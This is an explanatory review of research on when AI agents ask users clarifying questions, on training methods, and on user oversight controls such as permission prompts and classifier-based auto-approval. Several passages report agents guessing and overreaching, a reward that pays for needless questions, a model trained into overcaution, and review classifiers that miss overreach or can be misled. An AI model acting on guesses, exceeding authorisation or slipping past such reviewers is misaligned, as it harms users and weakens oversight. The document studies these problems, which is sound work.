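A single sentence about the user can also change how often a model asks. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. The benefit of asking, measured by partial progress on the tasks, was about a third smaller in the second case. The model asked most often on outcome-critical tasks with the waiting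 user and least often on benign tasks with the executive. This is roughly what the cost-of-asking rules recommend, although the researchers gave the model no numbers.

An agent can also respond to a vague request by stating an assumption and proceeding. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, puts such responses in a separate category. HiL-Bench gives no credit for them, but users may often prefer them. Stating the assumption helps when the user can still object, as when an agent writes "I'm assuming you mean Thursday's trip" before a search. After a booking that can't be undone, the same message would only explain the mistake.

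### When an answer comes too late

An agent can ask a good question too late for the answer to be useful. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much the timing of an answer matters, separately from the agent's ability to ask for it. They took 84 tasks from LHAW, disabled the agent's tool for asking questions, and sent the missing information as a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

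The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the same model needed when it had complete instructions. In other runs, the model had the information from the start or never received it. The models were from late 2025. Success again means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| What was missing | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
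| Goal, tool use | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, tool use | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, code repair | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In tool-use tasks, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through did almost as well as agents that knew it from the start, while agents that learned it 70% of the way through did no better than those that never learned it. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came after the first or second action. An agent that doesn't know what it is supposed to produce should find out almost immediately.

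Performance declined more gradually for missing inputs, from 0.46 when the answer came after 10% of the work to 0.36 when it came after half. Agents can partly make up for a missing input by exploring, such as by listing a database's tables until they find the right one. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer about an input keeps its value until about halfway. But 0.36 is only 0.03 better than with no answer, a difference of about one case out of 28, and most of the benefit had already gone by 30%.

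To explain these curves, Gulati and colleagues propose a limit on how much a late answer can be worth:

$$\mathrm{VOI}_d(t)\le \mathrm{VOI}_d(0)\,\bigl(1-C_d(t)\bigr).$$

Here $\mathrm{VOI}_d(t)$ is the value of learning the missing information $d$ after $t$ actions, and the commitment $C_d(t)$ is the fraction of those actions that depended on $d$. In the tool-use tasks, knowing the goal from the start raised success by 0.40. If three quarters of the actions so far had depended on the goal, learning the goal at that point could add at most 0.10, which happens to be the gain they measured at 30%. They argue that nearly every action depends on the goal, while an input affects only the steps that use it. But the curves only illustrate the bound and don't test it, because they never measured commitment.

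The bound also assumes that an agent can't undo its actions. Suppose the flight agent lists the user's bookings, searches for Friday flights to replace Thursday's trip, and then learns that the user meant Monday's trip. One of its two actions depended on the missing information, so the bound implies that the answer has lost at least half its value. But the agent only has to repeat one search. Once it has made an irreversible booking, the answer is worth almost nothing. The deadline for asking which trip to move is therefore just before the booking, regardless of how much of the work is done by then.

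Late answers were more useful in code repair, possibly because code is easy to rewrite. Agents that learned the goal after 90% of the work still had a success rate of 0.71, against 0.46 for agents that never learned it. The study's abstract describes goal information as losing nearly all its value after 10% of the work, but this is true only of the tool-use tasks.

The study's data contradict the abstract's further claim that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none, whatever kind of information is missing. When a constraint was missing in code repair, success was 0.68 with an answer 90% of the way through and 0.56 with no answer. The clearest sign of harm is for missing inputs in tool use, where success was 0.25 with a late answer and 0.33 with none, a difference of about two cases. The samples are too small to show whether late answers do harm.

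Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide whether to ask questions, in 100 office-work sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Even these figures may overstate how much the models ask unprompted, because the models were warned that critical information might be missing and told to use the ask tool. Asking in half the sessions is hardly excessive under those instructions, though Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier.

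In LHAW, the same three models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of their attempts at office work. They rank in the same order as in the other study, but the rates are much higher. The two studies used different selections of tasks and different instructions, so any single asking rate reflects the test as much as the model.

When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the task, respectively. That would be far too late to learn the goal of a tool-use task. It is less clear that the delay did any harm in these office tasks, because the timing of an answer made little measurable difference. The agents mostly failed them even with complete information.

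### Simulated users

In all these experiments, the "user" is software that has the missing answer and gives it immediately. A real user may be away, may not know the answer, or may misunderstand the question.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people who played the customers in the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave complete information early and rarely sounded uncertain, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. The agent also has less to ask about when a user volunteers every detail.

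The error in simulated scores varies by task, so no single correction would turn them into scores with real people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model playing the customer, and the agent's success rate on shop tasks moved from 67% to 76%. They then compared simulated customers with people in the United States. On tasks the agent completed 60% of the time with a simulated customer, it succeeded with people only 39% of the time. On the hardest tasks, it never succeeded with the simulated customer but did with 31% of people.

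These two studies tested conversations rather than ask tools, so they apply only indirectly to LHAW and HiL-Bench. A perfectly informed user who never tires of questions probably makes asking look more useful than it is. But HiL-Bench's simulated human is in one respect less helpful than a person, because it rejects broad questions as irrelevant and answers only one part of a question that covers two gaps. A colleague who heard "What exactly do you mean by a quick pit stop, and which season?" would normally answer both parts.

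### Models from late 2026

The newest models do much better on HiL-Bench. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the public leaderboard, included these scores in early December 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4% |

The scores appear to be the share of all tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 24% by that measure in the original study, so the test conditions have probably changed, and comparisons within the leaderboard are safer. Even so, the improvement is large, since the best models now score about as high as the early-2026 models did when they had all the information from the start.

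Since an agent can rarely solve a task without resolving every gap, the leading models must be asking about far more of the gaps than their predecessors did. It's unclear whether they also ask more needless questions, because the ranking doesn't include Ask-F1 for the new models. Two thirds of the tasks are public, and training on a reward based on Ask-F1 improves results, so some developers may have trained their models for this kind of test. Scale Labs also tells every agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve.

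Agents asked much less often in *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which ran five models from the second half of 2026 in four harnesses, with 20,160 runs in total. The benchmark made the goal, context or constraints of 48 tasks ambiguous or missing. In three of the harnesses, agents asked for clarification in 8.5–10.7% of the runs with such a gap. In the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6%. One of the models was GLM-5.3, which scores 58% on the HiL-Bench leaderboard.

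Nobody answered the questions in AM-Bench. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run containing a question with the same agent's average result on the task with complete information. By this estimate, answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a constraint was missing. The difference comes mostly from how often the agents asked. They succeeded 76.5% of the time with complete information, so the estimates imply that they asked in about 30% of the runs with a missing goal and about 4% of those with a missing constraint.

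An agent that doesn't know its goal tends to get stuck, which gives it a reason to ask, but it can keep working without knowing a constraint such as the user's fare limit. With the constraints removed, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, and broke at least one of the removed constraints every time. This is a harsh test, since the agents had little chance of discovering some of those constraints. But they also did badly when the constraints were present but unclear, completing 72.3% of the tasks and following the constraints in fewer than half of those.

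## Training models to choose between acting and asking

An agent that guesses a missing detail and finishes the job may be doing what its training rewarded. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A score based only on the final result doesn't measure whether the agent had good grounds for what it did.

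### Why guessing pays

Suppose the flight agent trains on requests from travellers with two bookings. An attempt scores 1 if the right trip ends up on Friday and 0 otherwise. Asking which trip to move and guessing correctly both score 1, so training reinforces them equally. A wrong guess scores 0, so the agent should eventually learn to ask, provided that someone answers. But if the training environment has no simulated user, asking gets no reply and scores 0. Guessing then scores higher on average, even if it is right only one time in ten. Moving the wrong trip also scores 0, the same as moving neither.

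Most agent benchmarks reward lucky guesses in the same way. According to Trinh and colleagues, training on human preferences doesn't fix this, because it doesn't penalise an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem.

*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an agent that got the right result by luck. The agent had to set a ticket's priority according to the number of characters in two files. It ran the counting command on the folder's name instead of the files, so it never learned the counts. It then set the priority to 2, which happened to be correct. A score based only on the final priority would reward this attempt as much as one that had counted the characters.

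### Written guidance

The easiest remedy is to tell the model when to ask. Developers can do this in the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every request. Such instructions can have a large effect, as they did for Codex in HiL-Dynamics when combined with a second ask tool. AI companies also publish documents describing how they want their models to behave in general, and use these documents to guide training.

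In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It gave the example of a misunderstanding in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. This sometimes means acting on an assumption. In an example reported in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may use a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows the user this assumption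 and lets them correct it.

Several of the new examples concern purchases and travel. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one close to the flight case. A user tells the model to get a 150-dollar change fee waived by any means, but the airline waives it only for bereaved travellers. The model must not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In another example, before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose limits of 4,000 dollars and 24 hours, then stay within them even if exceeding them would serve the user. Agreeing on limits at the start could replace many smaller questions later.

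In another pair of examples, a user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later requests a chocolate cake, the model should check whether they want to make an exception. If they request cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without asking.

An agent may also need to ask a question when a request seems complete. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes an example in which a user wants chicken pad Thai from any nearby restaurant for under 20 dollars, and an old order confirmation mentions the user's severe peanut allergy. The recommended response is to find a restaurant and, before ordering, ask whether to add a note about the allergy. The spec rejects both ignoring the allergy and adding the note without asking. Mowshowitz agrees with the principle but finds the example odd, since pad Thai normally contains peanuts.

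His broader criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. The flight agent should clearly ask about a 150-dollar fee, for instance, but the example doesn't settle whether it should ask about a 15-dollar one. Users can also explicitly override the principle about controlling and communicating side effects, because OpenAI has made it a user-level principle.

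Mowshowitz contrasts these principles and rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. An approach based on character presumably relies more on the model's judgment about whether to ask, which makes it less dependent on well-chosen examples but harder to check.

Writing a rule down also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models don't yet fully follow the updated guidelines, and that OpenAI is exploring new training methods so that they will. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec a "north star" for OpenAI's models, and the company has a set of tests for how well the models follow it.

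### Paying for useful questions

Trinh and colleagues tried to teach asking directly, by rewarding a model for good questions. The obvious reward was Ask-F1, their combined measure of how many gaps an agent resolves and how many of its questions are relevant. But a single score at the end of a long task gives the model little indication of which questions helped. They therefore rewarded each question $q$ separately:

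$$r(q)=\begin{cases}+0.3 & \text{if } q \text{ is about a gap in the task}\\ -0.1 & \text{if } q \text{ is irrelevant or repeats a resolved gap}\end{cases}$$

At the end, they added the share of the task's gaps that the agent had found, for a total of

$$R=\sum_q r(q)+\frac{|B_{\text{found}}|}{|B|}.$$

An agent that uses four questions to find all four gaps in a task earns $4\times0.3+1=2.2$. If it also asks twelve irrelevant questions, it earns 1.0. An agent that asks nothing earns 0, even if it guesses everything correctly.

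Trinh and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and kept 30 tasks of each kind for testing. *HiL Bench*, the version of the paper on Scale AI's website, includes these results for models trained and tested on the same kind of task:

| Test | Before training | After training |
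|---|---|---|
| Databases, Ask-F1 | 18% | 46% |
| Databases, tasks solved | 11% | 24% |
| Software, Ask-F1 | 4% | 21% |
| Software, tasks solved | 1% | 7% |

The improvements in tasks solved amount to about four of the 30 database test tasks and two of the 30 software test tasks. The gains in Ask-F1 are larger and are better evidence that the training worked.

Some of the improvement carried over to the other kind of task. In the chart, the model trained on software appears to reach an Ask-F1 of 30% on databases, and the model trained on databases appears to reach 12% on software. In each case the gain is a little less than half the gain from training on the same kind of task. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve alone.

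A simpler explanation is that the model learned how to use this particular ask tool. The simulated human, played by Llama 3.3 70B, accepts only narrow questions in both kinds of task, so a model that learned to ask more often and more narrowly would improve on both. The simulated human also missed 9% of relevant questions in a check against human judgments. Training against it could teach a model to phrase questions in a way that suits Llama rather than people.

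The reward is also generous to unnecessary questions. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 for the question and 0.25 for the larger share of gaps found, while an irrelevant question costs only 0.1. If a question has probability $p$ of finding a new gap, asking it pays whenever

$$0.55p>0.1(1-p),$$

or when $p$ is above about 15%. An agent can therefore ask five irrelevant questions for every useful one and still come out ahead. Trinh and colleagues deliberately made the bonus larger than the penalty so that the model would experiment with questions. In their tests, the share of relevant questions rose after training, so the model did not exploit this generosity. But every task had at least three gaps, so the model never practised on a request that needed no questions.

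That could matter for the flight agent, since many users have only one booking and one suitable flight. Adding complete tasks to the training would help, because each question in them would lower the reward by 0.1 and earn nothing. The reward also has no term for completing the task, so an agent that asks which trip to move and then moves the wrong one gets the same reward as an agent that moves the right one. A developer would have to add a reward for success and a larger penalty for mistakes that can't be undone.

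### Keeping the model unsure of its mistakes

When2Call, a benchmark published in 2025, tests a wider choice among answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for information, and admitting that the model can't help. Zhou and colleagues used its training data to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, with a method they call TRUST. They sampled four responses to each prompt and trained the model to make those with above-average rewards more likely.

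They found that rewarding correct decisions can make a model more confident in its wrong ones. They measured confidence by perplexity, which for a response $z$ to a prompt $s$ is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(z\mid s)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_j\log p(z_j\mid s,z_{<j})\right).$$

Here $|z|$ is the length of the response in tokens. Lower perplexity means more confidence. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25, and at 0.5 it is 2. In the original model, wrong decisions tended to have higher perplexity than correct ones, and the two distributions overlapped by 34.5%. After training on correct decisions alone, the overlap rose to 70.2%. Low confidence became a much less reliable sign of a mistake, which is a problem for any agent that uses it to decide when to ask.

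TRUST adds a term for the difference in confidence. Let $m$ be the average perplexity of wrong responses minus that of correct responses. The method converts this difference into a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the reward for the decision by it:

$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/0.1}},\qquad R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{answer}}+c\,R_{\text{decision}}.$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ rewards a valid, consistent output and $R_{\text{answer}}$ rewards the right content. $R_{\text{decision}}$ is 3 for the correct choice among the four. It is 2 if the model confuses answering with calling a tool, or asking with declining, and 1 for any other mistake. The results were:

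| Measure | Original model | Trained without $c$ | Trained with $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on When2Call | 69.4% | 72.5% | 80.8% |
| Unsupported tool calls | 41.5% | 5.7% | 17.8% |
| Direct answers given wrongly | 17.1% | 24.8% | 5.1% |
| Overlap in perplexity | 34.5% | 70.2% | 35.3% |
| Overall score on ToolSandbox | 52.9 | 39.4 | 56.4 |
| ToolSandbox tasks with missing information | 90.8 | 96.0 | 94.4 |

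ToolSandbox is a benchmark in which an agent carries out longer tasks with tools and a simulated user. The model trained without $c$ did best on this benchmark when information was missing, but its overall score fell by 13.5 points. Zhou and colleagues explain that the model had become too cautious about calling tools. Training on isolated decisions can therefore make an agent better at noticing when it should stop but worse overall at longer tasks.

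TRUST avoided most of this damage. On another benchmark of tool use, its success rate rose from 35% to 45.5% in conversations with a missing argument but fell from 51% to 34.5% in conversations with a long context.

Training with TRUST can reduce both failures to ask and unnecessary questions, as two of the paper's examples illustrate. In one, a user wanted to add a company's stock to a watchlist but didn't name the company. A comparison model chose Apple and added it, while the TRUST model asked for the name. In the other, the comparison model asked the user for postcodes that it could have found with a tool, and the TRUST model looked them up.

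The added term has a large measured benefit, but the formula doesn't fully explain why. All the responses to a prompt share the same $c$, and the training algorithm compares only responses to the same prompt. The term therefore can't reward one response for being more appropriately confident than another. It only changes how much the decision counts relative to the format and the answer. When the model is more confident in its wrong responses than in its correct ones, $c$ is low and the decision counts for less, which seems backwards.

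The partial credit is also questionable. If the right step is to search for the user's bookings, a made-up answer earns a decision score of 2 and a needless question earns 1. The question would waste a few seconds, while the made-up answer could leave the user believing that their flight had moved.

Zhou and colleagues also applied TRUST to whole conversations, with a different, 8-billion-parameter model. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, read each conversation, picked up to two important turns and labelled the right choice at each. Training with TRUST gave a ToolSandbox score of 68.3, compared with 61.2 for a similar method without these labels. But in the paper's own comparison, Qwen3-235B made only 42.3% of decisions correctly on When2Call. Labelling was easier because it could see how each conversation turned out, but some of its labels are probably wrong. Zhou and colleagues also instructed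 it to favour types of decision that had been rare so far when several turns were equally suitable. This gives the trained model more examples of asking, but the training data doesn't show how often an agent should ask in practice.

### Trying every option from the same point

A record of a past task shows what happened after the agent asked or acted, but not what would have happened if it had made the other choice. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, solve this problem by copying the environment. Their system, SURE-Act, leaves the agent unchanged and trains a small separate model, the controller, to choose the type of the agent's next action.

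At each decision point in a ToolSandbox task, Liu and colleagues saved the state of the environment and made a copy for each available type of action: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change, or making an irreversible one. In each copy, they forced the agent to take that type of action for one turn and then let it finish the task as it normally would. They scored the result as

$$y=s-\lambda c-\eta r,$$

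where $s$ is success, $c$ is the cost of the interaction, and $r$ is 1 if a critical error occurred and 0 otherwise. A critical error is an irreversible action that the environment accepted without the required authorisation. Both weights, $\lambda$ and $\eta$, were 1. The resulting dataset covers 1,036 decision points and 3,115 outcomes.

This score can distinguish a lucky guess from a checked answer. Suppose the agent asks which trip to move and then makes the right booking, with a penalty of 0.3. Its score is $1-0.3=0.7$. If it books at once and happens to move the right trip, the penalty is only 0.1, but it loses another 1 because the user hadn't authorised the booking, so its score is $1-0.1-1=-0.1$.

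The controller reads the recent conversation and predicts $s$, $c$ and $r$ for each type of action. It then picks the type with the highest predicted score, and the original agent writes the question or tool call. Because the choice depends on differences between options, Liu and colleagues also trained the controller on pairs of actions from the same point. If action $a$ beat action $b$ by $g$, and $\hat Q_a$ and $\hat Q_b$ are the predicted scores, the loss is

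$$\max\{0,\ g-(\hat Q_a-\hat Q_b)\}.$$

In the flight example, asking beat booking by 0.8. A controller that predicted a lead of only 0.3 would incur a loss of 0.5.

The agent performed worse when the controller stayed in charge for the whole task. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the controller overrode 93% of decisions and lowered the ToolSandbox score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.071. This is probably because, in the training data, the agent returns to its normal behaviour after one forced action, so the data doesn't show the effect of many in a row. Liu and colleagues therefore added a stopping rule. If the controller proposes the same type of action three times in a row, it stops intervening before the third is carried out, and the original agent completes the task alone. This rule moves control from the controller to the agent, and the user gains control only if one of them asks a question.

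With this rule, the controller overrode 23% of decisions and raised the score by 0.034. On new groups of tasks, the gains were 0.058 for a 4-billion-parameter agent, 0.022 for the 8-billion one and 0.025 for a 14-billion one. The effect on the score depends on the exact limit. In a separate test on the new tasks with the 8-billion-parameter agent, withdrawing at the second identical proposal raised the score by 0.036, while waiting until the fifth lowered it by 0.007.

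These gains are uncertain. Many ToolSandbox tasks are variants of one another, so Liu and colleagues also resampled whole families of related tasks to estimate how well the results would generalise. This gave a 95% interval for the largest gain of −0.006 to 0.130, which includes zero. On the new tasks, the controller was no better than chance at recognising the best type of action. Some of the gain may therefore come from occasionally interrupting the agent's usual behaviour, whatever action the controller picks.

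The training data is also noisy because each option had only one trial. When Liu and colleagues repeated the trials, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points.

SURE-Act performs poorly at choosing between acting and asking. Its controller chose to ask in only 0.36% of decisions. Liu and colleagues also tested it on 24 pairs of cases in which the same missing fact was either in the environment, where the agent could look it up, or known only to the user. The controller should have switched from searching to asking when only the user knew the fact, but it did so in none of the pairs. The agent also made more critical errors with SURE-Act than without it, so its higher scores came from completing more of the work, not from acting more safely.

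The loss function may contribute to the lack of questions. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss can favour the option that is better in more cases over the one that is better on average. In their example, one option is worse than the other by 0.1 in 89% of cases and better by 0.9 in the remaining 11%. It is better by 0.01 on average, but a controller trained with this loss learns to reject it. Questions often follow this pattern, since most take a little of the user's time and a few prevent a serious mistake.

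Flawed scoring can also train a model to hand over control far too often. Liu and colleagues tried their method on a second benchmark, τ²-bench, which gives zero to any conversation that hasn't ended naturally, but they cut off each trial after a fixed number of turns. Handing the customer over to someone else ended the conversation at once, so it was the only option that could score above zero, and the controllers chose it in all 6,771 test decisions.

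## How much autonomy users grant, and how they take control back

Training affects how often an agent asks, but its user also decides how much it may do without asking. The user has five main means of control, each with its own cost in attention:

| Control | What the user has to do | What can go wrong with the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each call | Read and answer every prompt | The user approves the wrong trip without reading closely |
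| Standing permission | Accept or write a rule once | A rule made for a free change also covers one costing 180 dollars |
| Automatic approval | Nothing | The agent can make any booking its tool allows |
| Review by a second model | Deal with the few calls it refers back | The reviewer doesn't know that there were two bookings |
| Interruption | Watch the agent work | The booking is complete before the user can react |

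Most of the evidence about how people use these controls comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale.

### Approving each call

When a call needs approval, the harness pauses until the user answers. In Anthropic's toolkit, the user can allow, edit or refuse the call, save a rule for similar calls, or give a reason for a refusal, which Claude then receives. If the flight agent proposed to move Thursday's trip, the user could reject the call with the words "the other one", and the agent could use that reply to continue.

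Answering one permission prompt takes a few seconds, but a long session can produce hundreds. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster. Of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

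Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the calls are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. A better test is an experiment Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing approvals with its own product. Even so, these caveats probably don't fully account for a rate as low as 5%.

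Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't help if the prompt leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

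People who carefully check an agent's finished work don't necessarily check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, but the difference was not significant. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely than the rest to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%). Wu and colleagues suspected this was because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the association remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

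Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to carelessly approve destructive commands or access to sensitive data. The equivalent for the flight agent would be a prompt that shows the old and new flights side by side, with the difference in price.

### Standing permissions and automatic approval

A standing permission is a rule that lets matching calls run without a prompt. It saves the user a lot of attention, but they approve future calls without seeing them. Someone who clicks "always allow" after a correct change that cost nothing has also allowed `change_booking` to move any other trip at any fare.

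People often click "Always Allow" without meaning to grant as much autonomy as it gives. In the small study *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used it simply to get rid of prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allow any program in Python or a similar language, which in practice allows almost anything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found the same habit inside OpenAI. One user's rule allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

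Narrower rules are an improvement. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a design in which "Always Allow" applied only within a boundary, such as one project folder, and participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. A similar rule for the flight agent could let it change one booking if the change costs nothing extra. But people find it hard to decide on rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. When offered standing rules, participants mostly chose "ask".

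Automatic approval removes the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, according to the same Anthropic article. Automatic approval is safer inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that approving sandboxed actions automatically cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, and warns that this works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. A sandbox would do little for the flight agent, because a booking has to take effect outside it.

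### Review by a second model

Companies now offer a compromise in which a second model reviews the risky calls. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's version. Claude Code first lets through tools that can't change anything, calls that the user's narrower rules allow, and edits inside the project folder. The remaining calls go to a classifier, a model that judges whether the user authorised the action. The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is tuned to err towards blocking. If it flags a call, a second stage reasons about the call before deciding.

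When the classifier blocks a call, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

In tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but counted weak evidence as consent. For example, it treated a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the code's history.

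Anthropic designed the classifier to block, among other cases, an agent that is told "cancel my job" and tries to delete the job with the closest name. Choosing between two trips in the flight problem is the same kind of guess. But the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's calls. Anthropic withholds tool results so that a malicious web page can't influence the verdict, and withholds Claude's own explanations for a similar reason. The classifier would therefore receive a booking reference but not whether the search had found one booking or two, and would have to either block some harmless changes or let some guesses through.

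In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in those sessions, but it was probably few, given the earlier figure of 0.4%. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

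OpenAI's version, Auto-review, reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. In an illustration based on internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for all 720. The reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overreached. But Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead it and say that it doesn't guarantee security.

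Cursor also has a feature called Auto-review. According to the company's own figures, which Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in this mode include at least one interruption. They contrast this with some enterprise customers who previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked. The comparison is loose because the 4% excludes the many actions that never reach the classifier, and the 40% comes from selected customers.

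Cursor's classifier can open files before it decides, which should help with commands such as `python3 setup.py`. The company tested it on 6,122 labelled actions from its own developers' work and on invented dangerous cases. It also ran cases more than once to find inconsistent verdicts. Cursor's figures show that Auto-review rarely interrupts users, but they don't show how well it protects them, because the company hasn't published how many dangerous actions the classifier misses.

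### Interruption

A user can also stop the agent while it works, or send it a new instruction. When all goes well, the user spends only the time it takes to watch. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Many interruptions therefore give the agent a clarification it didn't ask for.

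Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. If the flight agent writes that it is looking for a replacement for Thursday's trip, the user has a few seconds to object. Once it calls the booking tool, interrupting it is too late to prevent the booking.

### Grading autonomy by the user's role

These controls can be combined in many ways, so researchers have looked for simpler scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the role left to the user:

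| Level | User's role | A version of the flight agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the change, and the agent looks things up on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks what kind of departure the user would like |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks a flight and asks for a yes before booking |
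| 5 | Observer | The agent books, and the user can only read the log or switch it off |

At level 3, the user can no longer take over the work directly but can still shape it through feedback. At level 4, the agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. One concern raised with the framework was that approvers would stop paying attention and approve everything, and later evidence on permission prompts supports this concern.

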